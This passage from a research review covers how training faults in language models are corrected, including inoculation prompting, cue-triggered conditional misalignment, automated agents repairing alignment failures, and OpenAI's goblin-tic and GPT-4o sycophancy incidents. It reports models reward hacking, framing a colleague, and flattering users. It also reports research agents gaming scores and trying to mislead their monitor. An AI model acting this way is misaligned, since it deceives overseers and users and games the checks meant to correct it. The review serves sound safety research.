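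Across four settings, this reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the abilities the training was meant to teach. Prompts that elicited more of the behaviour before training generally gave better protection, so a developer can screen candidate prompts with little compute.

All four settings used supervised fine-tuning, and results from reinforcement learning are less consistent. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, inoculation prompts gave only modest protection against learning the exploit. In some runs the model learned it almost completely, and the most protective prompt reduced programming ability the most.

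Inoculation prompting is also meant to stop a narrow fault from spreading. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start to give dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined whether reward hacking also leads to emergent misalignment. They tried to reproduce an Anthropic finding with open models.

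Most of the models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version of Olmo-7B framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, while its misbehaviour rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. The model learned to exploit the tasks under all six system prompts tried, some of which permitted or requested reward hacking. On two tests, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts. There was only one run per prompt, so these results are weak evidence for or against inoculation prompting.

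### Faults that return with the right cue

A correction can also leave a fault in place but restrict it to certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned.

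But the misbehaviour returned when a system prompt included an instruction to put answers in a Python template. The rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. The template only resembled the context in which the model had learned to write insecure code, and contained no harmful request.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a repair that a developer might try after finding a problem. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python template, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The chat training therefore removed most of the misalignment, but the rest was much easier to find with a coding prompt than with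 a chat prompt.

An inoculation prompt can later trigger the behavior it was meant to suppress. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. When researchers included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training and left it out afterward, the model almost never did this. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also responded this way when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording was similar. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of prompts triggered the behavior.

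Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model normally learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Given the original inoculation prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if from another model's. After training on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the original no longer triggered misbehaviour. When the experiment was repeated, learning from its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

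Given these results, developers can test a repair by repeating the safety questions in the style of the training data that caused the fault, provided they know which data that was. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the interventions potentially useful, because they often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present.

### Letting AI systems search for repairs

Finding a repair usually takes many rounds of training and testing, and some researchers now give this work to AI agents. In an early example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent of the same name to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a larger system on ten kinds of failure.

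For each failure, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor checked the code, and the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and shared the score with all five agents. Most methods trained the model on examples built from its own outputs, because the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

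Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the repair closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0%, while one that closed 60% on all three would score 60%.

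| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but could not see the test questions. The researchers kept one more benchmark for each failure entirely secret. On all ten secret benchmarks, the top method on the agents' leaderboard did better than the untrained model. The researchers then used the secret scores to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult situations over several turns of conversation. The repaired models did better on almost every Petri comparison,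 and the methods also worked on larger models.

In a separate test, repairs the agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. This fits the earlier evidence that a correction can improve the measure it targets without fixing the underlying problem. Using several benchmarks makes this less likely, but a reward-seeking model could pass all of them, and Petri too, if it recognised what the graders rewarded.

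### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method for one of seven failures. For all seven failures, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The paper does not present this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could try again more than a hundred times. This was a serious disadvantage because an idea that improved most of the benchmarks but missed one scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero.

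Picking the best of about 150 methods also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. This would not explain the largest differences in the study, but it could matter where the scores were close.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The human figure appears to be an average over all the human researchers' ideas for reducing deception. The best human idea that passed the ability checks closed at least half the gap, so the automated researchers' advantage over it was much smaller.

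The researchers also gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea as a starting point. These groups did about as well as those that chose their own direction. Human researchers still decided which failures to study and how to measure them.

### Cheating and side effects

Agents that search for a high score can themselves hack the reward. Chen and colleagues used language models to review 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported repair. The reviewing models may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

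The repairs may also have had side effects that the tests did not cover. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced performance on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but methods that caused small losses, or losses in other abilities, could still pass. The agents in the main experiments also worked on one failure at a time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repairing one failure can worsen another.

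In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, working on all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse, made Opus more likely to notice that it was being tested, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best method had closed 65% of the safety gap with roughly 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

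Here Petri supplied both the final result and the score that the agent tried to improve, so this is weaker evidence of a general repair than the tests on secret benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of their repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which o3 became more responsive to its grader.

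## Case reports from deployed systems

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on failures that people had already named and could measure. Deployed products also develop faults that nobody was looking for, and outsiders learn how these are corrected mostly from the developers. OpenAI has published accounts that trace two such faults from cause to repair: a mostly harmless verbal habit, and flattery of users that an update to ChatGPT introduced. Both accounts cover full-scale training and real users, which experiments on small open models cannot reproduce. But neither includes a comparison group, such as a second model trained the same way without the suspected cause.

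### A habit of mentioning goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. No test score dropped. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The percentages are also a poor guide to how common the words were, because a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses would also be a 175% increase.

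Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with an instruction to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

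This narrowed the search but did not identify the cause. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, in which case nothing is wrong. The instruction to be playful might have produced the goblins by itself, and a developer could then fix the problem by rewording the instruction. Or training might have taught the model to mention goblins by rewarding it for doing so.

### Comparing answers to the same task

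OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to go through outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. The company compared how the reward signals had scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

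Comparing outputs for the same task matters because goblins may appear mostly in tasks, such as stories, that receive high rewards anyway. Lamparth and colleagues measured scores relative to each prompt's average for the same reason.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creature words. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more would favour creature words about once in 75 tries. This is fairly good evidence that the reward favoured these words, though it is weaker if OpenAI checked many signals and reported the one that stood out. The percentage also doesn't show how many points the reward added for a word like "goblin".

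Answers that mention goblins are probably playful in other ways too. They may have been rewarded for that playfulness, as the designers intended, and goblins may have spread only because they appeared in playful answers. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so. The distinction matters for the repair, because a reward for whimsy in general would favour other whimsical words once the goblins were gone. When OpenAI searched further, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

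### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same factor in both. If the rate with the prompt went from 1% to 5%, for instance, the rate without it might go from 0.01% to 0.05%. The second rate would still be tiny, but it would apply to almost all of ChatGPT's traffic.

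OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, which is plausible since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But the parallel rise is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because anything else in the training run that encouraged creature words would also have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would have shown how much of the rise that reward caused.

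Developers also reuse a model's outputs as training data, which can carry a habit from one stage of training to the next. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards playful answers, and some of them contain a goblin.
2. The model produces goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns from these examples to produce goblins more readily still.

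If a habit became 50% more common in each round, it would be more than seven times as common after five rounds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples even if no reward still favours them, so removing the faulty reward would not stop the loop while the old outputs remained in the data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but did not measure how much they contributed to the habit.

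### Four repairs and the missing check

OpenAI made four changes, which act at different points.

| Repair | What it changes | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The prompts that ChatGPT gives the model | Fewer mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | What training reinforces | None |
| Filtering creature words out of the training data | What the model imitates | None |
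| Adding a written instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex | What the model reads before it answers | None |

About two thirds of the goblin mentions came from Nerdy responses, so retiring that personality could have removed them without any change to the model. The problem persisted in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered with the Nerdy personality but which mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the model's behavior can't be used to judge whether the changes to the reward and the data worked.

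Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction against this as a stopgap. The instruction, as printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who liked the goblins. The company evidently expected the goblins to return, which means the instruction hid the habit but left the learned preference in place.

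A proper test of the repair would require a model trained from the start without the faulty reward and on filtered data. OpenAI's published rates stop at GPT-5.5, so they do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra. They also do not show whether another tic replaced the goblins, which would be a trivial case of bias substitution. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. They found one user's complaint that Astra's prose was dense and tiring to read, but a single impression cannot show whether this is related to the earlier repair.

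Outsiders could check little of this. In the LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a tester asked five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, ten times each. Without the Codex instructions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the others never did. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, so the test could easily have missed a habit that was obvious across millions of conversations. The question also invited mentions of literal goblins, while the habit was to use them in metaphors about other things.

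### The update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions.

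The GPT‑4o update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers just as paid raters do. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

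Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately, but changes that seem harmless alone can together make a model sycophantic. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a frank one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6 points. With either signal alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.4 points lower than the frank one, but with both it scores 0.2 points higher. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore miss the problem, which only a sycophancy test of the combined model could reveal.

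### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The model generally looked good on automated evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users who kept the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

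An A/B test has a comparison group and can reliably show that users prefer one version. OpenAI's test measured approval through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs ratings, so good ratings were a poor check on whether that reward had done harm. Users could also rate a comforting reply before they had acted on it. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment had the same weakness at the first rating, when the misleading chatbot scored about as well as the honest one.

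Some expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model at length before release, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite favourable measurements. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

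This case does not show that the expert testers should have had a veto, because OpenAI does not say how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was not much of a warning.

### The rollback and what it could show

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

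The change in behaviour appeared when the update arrived, which is reasonable evidence that the update caused it. The sequence cannot show which part of the update was responsible, because the rollback removed every part at once. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or publish sycophancy scores from before and after the update. In its second post, it still called its explanation an early assessment.

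Restoring the previous version also restored whatever sycophancy it had. The critical commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse. It calls OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and cites *Rolling Stone* reporting on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced.

In its longer-term response, OpenAI mostly changed the checks between rounds of training. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It planned an early trial for volunteers, gave more weight to hands-on testing and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. This change addresses the cause the company had named, but OpenAI gave no details of how it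 would measure long-term satisfaction.

A controlled experiment supports part of OpenAI's account. As Wu and colleagues describe in their review of verbal tics, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. Training a model to be pleasant can therefore make it less truthful in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but does not confirm it, because the April update changed the reward rather than using this kind of fine-tuning.

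### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

If OpenAI's new checks worked, later models should be less sycophantic. This is hard to measure from outside the company because sycophancy takes several forms, and a model can show one without another.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respond when a user objects. They gave each model 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They then replayed the conversation with one added line from the user and asked for a final answer. A control condition omitted that line but was otherwise identical. They measured the line's effect as the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it, so a model that changes its answers equally often without the line does not count as sycophantic.

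The table shows this effect for four models, in percentage points. In one condition the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict. In the other, the user only said, "I don't think your answer is right."

| Model | User states the opposite view | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
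| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A developer who tested only one kind could conclude that a model was fixed and miss the effect of the other. The effect also depended on how settled the model's view was. For Sonnet 5, it was 91.7 points on the ten stories where its answers had been most evenly divided.

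A model can be right to change its answer when a user objects, because the user is sometimes correct. Huang and Zhang did not treat the stories' consensus answers as the truth, so they also used arithmetic problems to see whether a changed answer was a correction or a mistake. Two models that both gave way behaved differently on these problems. Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged, and when it did, it usually reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new calculation, and when the user stated the opposite view, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. The objection usefully prompted Sonnet to check its answer, but Haiku gave it more weight than it deserved.

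GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer to the stories in only 2 of 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" This is a striking result for an OpenAI model, but it is hard to attribute to the reforms of 2025, because GPT-5 mini, which also came after GPT-4o, shifted most of all the models when a user stated the opposite view. Astra also had the advantage of keeping a record of its earlier reasoning, while most of the other models ran without visible reasoning. Huang and Zhang did not score the stories for correctness, so the result does not show that Astra would change its answer when a user was right.

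Holding to a verdict is also different from avoiding flattery, and flattery was GPT-4o's main fault. Cheng and colleagues studied something closer to flattery in a *Science* paper, which Wu and colleagues summarise. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more, so a thumbs-up button would record their preference but not the harm.

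In Anthropic's automated audit of its own models, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Each average comes from about 4,000 simulated investigations. The scores can be used to compare the two models under the same procedure, but they do not measure how often either model flatters users in everyday conversations.

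### Which faults become public

Both of OpenAI's accounts concern faults that users had already noticed. The GPT-4o update drew public complaints within days. In the goblin case, Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) notes that *Wired* reported the instruction in Codex one day before OpenAI explained it. A company has more reason to explain a fault that people are already joking or worrying about than to publish one that it found and fixed quietly, or tried to fix and could not.

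Published cases are likely to overrepresent conspicuous faults. Users can easily notice a model mentioning goblins in an answer about ovens. But if a reward made a model slightly too confident about drug doses, no single answer would look odd, and users would have no word to search for. A developer could look for such a fault with the same comparison that OpenAI used, by taking many answers to one question and checking whether the reward gives higher scores to the more confident ones regardless of accuracy. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not have the training outputs and the scores from each reward signal.

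Testers may not know which version of a model they are testing. Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service on 25 September 2026, three days after launch, to reduce repeated tool calls, but kept the model name. It disclosed the exact time of the change, so testers can tell which results came before it. Without that disclosure, two tests of the same named model could disagree because only one used the repaired version.

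## Studies of human learning and how far they apply to machines

Psychologists were studying overconfidence and misleading experience in people long before chat assistants existed. They studied when practice teaches a sound rule, when it teaches a faulty one, and which kinds of feedback correct the fault. Their results could guide the design of feedback for AI systems if they depend on something that people and machines share.

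### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people have tacit knowledge, which they show in skilled performance but cannot fully put into words. For example, someone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features they recognised.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. By asking them about particular infants, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on experience with adults would have misread them. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which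 became the basis of a course for new staff.

Kahneman and Klein accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's explanation that intuition is recognition. A cue brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. On this account, feedback can build a skill that nobody can describe, and it can also build a fault that the person may not notice.

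### Learning in one setting and judging in another

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He predicted the disease after feeling patients' tongues and was always right, but he was carrying typhoid from one patient to the next on his hands.

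Every outcome confirmed the physician's rule. He would have scored perfectly on a calibration test, and reviewing the outcomes would not have helped, because the patients really did develop typhoid. He needed a comparison, such as a group of patients whose tongues he looked at but did not touch.

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish between the setting where a person learns and the target setting, where the person uses what they learned. They describe six ways the two can match or fail to match, and illustrate them with a manager who hires people based on a test.

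| Relation between the settings | Hiring example |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The test predicts job performance perfectly |
| Match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly |
| Learning lacks some cases | The firm never hires low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would perform |
| Use covers only some of the learned cases | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know |
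| Partial overlap, for systematic reasons | The firm gives the people it hires excellent mentors, which raises their performance |
| Nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance |

The first two environments are kind and the other four are wicked. A kind environment that is very noisy can still be harder to predict than some wicked ones. Larger samples reduce the effect of random error, but they may not help when the mismatch is systematic. For example, the manager would not learn how low scorers would have performed by observing another thousand successful employees.

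A kind environment, where the setting people learn in matches the one where they apply their judgement, does not guarantee good judgement. Hogarth and colleagues call it a necessary condition, and attribute any remaining errors to the people themselves, who may combine good information badly. People also tend to assume that the two settings match. Even those who know that some cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them.

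Some wicked environments result from how an organisation works. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article in a business-learning publication, quotes an earlier book by Hogarth on the example of emergency-room doctors, who rarely learn what happened to their patients because other doctors take over the follow-up care. Diseases have reliable signs, so the problem is the feedback, and a hospital could improve it by telling these doctors how their patients fared. Commoncog argues that people can build a kinder learning environment even in a difficult field, for instance by recording each decision and reviewing it once the outcome is known.

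### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions served them well. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment must contain valid cues. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information is unlikely to reveal how a share will perform, because the share price would already reflect it.
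2. The person must have an opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that people do develop expertise in making decisions, but only under conditions that can be specified.

Designed feedback can help with the second condition but cannot create valid cues. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that such events are too complex to forecast. If that is right, no reward could make a model forecast them well either, but a proper scoring rule could still teach it to state suitably low confidence.

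Machines may be able to use cues that are too weak for people, though. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinical judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this advantage to consistency, since a formula gives a weak cue the same weight every time, while a person's use of it varies.

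The two conditions can hold for one part of a job and not another. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. It encourages overconfidence because people often cannot tell where their skill ends.

People also can't tell from their confidence which of their judgements are skilled. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure that he understood each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make a person very confident.

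### Training people to state honest confidence

Psychologists have also tried to correct overconfidence with feedback. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability assessments followed by comprehensive feedback. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. About a third of all the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

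One possible explanation is that people learned to adjust their numbers without learning to recognise which answers were doubtful. Someone who says 90% but is right 75% of the time can correct the error by saying 75% instead. On an easier task, where 90% would have been accurate, the same adjustment makes the person underconfident. In the early 1980s, researchers could reduce overconfidence but had not made people more sensitive to a task's difficulty.

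The same problem appears in some of the experiments on confidence rewards. Damani and colleagues' correction carried over only partly to other datasets, and one of Lee and Lee's models became better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks but remained almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The resemblance suggests measuring these two skills separately in both people and models, though it does not show that they fail for the same reason.

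In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) compared the effects on people of performance feedback, which concerns a person's own results, and environmental feedback, which concerns the subject matter. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence, while environmental feedback improved discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A reward based on stated confidence resembles performance feedback, so a model might need other training to learn what makes a question hard.

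Another approach changes how people think before they state their confidence. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) investigated whether people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest. Participants listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one. In the closest AI comparison, Damani and colleagues instructed the RLVR model to analyse uncertainty, which made little difference to its calibration.

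Experienced weather forecasters do well without special training of this kind. A 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, reposted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes them as "quite well calibrated". They have usually spent several years giving probabilities, and they find out quickly whether it rained. Unlike the typhoid doctor's examinations, their forecasts do not affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein note, though, that forecasters predict temperature and precipitation better than hail.

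In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) doubt that calibration is always a good target for training. They argue that people who learn each outcome before making the next assessment should expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 70% chance in each of ten districts, and one national swing decides them all. The party wins either all ten districts or none, so the forecaster looks too cautious by 30 percentage points or too confident by 70, even if 70% was a sensible figure. A model's calibration score can be misleading in the same way if many test questions depend on one fact that the model does not know.

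### Feedback that helps and feedback that harms

Outcome feedback shows people what happened in each case, while cognitive feedback can show them how the cues relate to the outcome. Suppose a manager expects a candidate to do well, based on a test and an interview, but the candidate does badly. The manager may have trusted the test too much or the interview too much, or the candidate may have been unlucky. The manager cannot tell which from one outcome. Cognitive feedback could show directly that the test predicts performance and the interview does not.

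Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback. When the content of the task gave people no hint about how the cues related to the outcome, they did better with cognitive feedback, even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. Noise therefore cannot be the only reason outcomes are hard to learn from.

Cognitive feedback has three components, according to a 1989 review that Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues summarise in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome, cognitive information describes how the person uses the cues, and functional validity information describes how well the person's judgements fit the task. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, a later paper by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, reports that the earlier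 experiment showed task information to be the necessary component. If so, showing people how little interviews predict, for example, would be more useful than showing them that they rely too much on interviews.

The robot experiments with cubes are a partial parallel, because the added reasons identified the cue that mattered. A person who reads that size matters can usually apply this immediately, but the reasons helped the reward model only when the training procedure stopped other features from explaining the choice.

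Feedback can also make performance worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person ahead of about 66% of those without feedback. But more than a third of the interventions reduced performance. If the effects followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be at least 0.95, more than twice the average benefit. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular kind of feedback will do.

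Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explained the harmful effects. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention from the task to themselves.

A test given during practice can miss another kind of harm. In some experiments, the feedback that produced the best performance during practice did not produce the best performance on a later or different task. Klein and Holly Baxter argued in 2009 that feedback from an instructor can speed learning during practice but hinder transfer to real work. A learner who is always told whether they are right gets little practice at judging from the situation whether something has gone wrong.

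Many studies of how to train judgement used students with little reason to master the task, and some trained them for only 10 to 15 minutes. These studies are weak evidence about what months of well-designed feedback could achieve.

### The six cases applied to AI

The mismatch between learning and use applies most directly to machines, because it concerns the information available rather than the learner's psychology. The table below matches the six relations to AI examples. Hogarth and colleagues did not make this mapping, and some examples could fit more than one row.

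| Relation between the settings | AI example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A network distinguishes stars from moons in pictures with the same layout as in training | None, until the layout changes |
| Match apart from random error | Some labels in the parity task are wrong at random | Cleaner labels or more data |
| Learning lacks some cases | The large box is red in every training pair | Pairs with a large blue box |
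| Use covers only some of the learned cases | A model learns to state 50% confidence on a mixture of easy and hard questions, but users ask only hard ones | A calibration check on users' questions |
| Partial overlap, for systematic reasons | A shopping chatbot's false claim raises the rating it receives | Ratings based on outcomes that the chatbot's wording cannot affect |
| Nothing in common | A reward model gives extra points for triple spaces | Remove the cue, then check the policy's answers |

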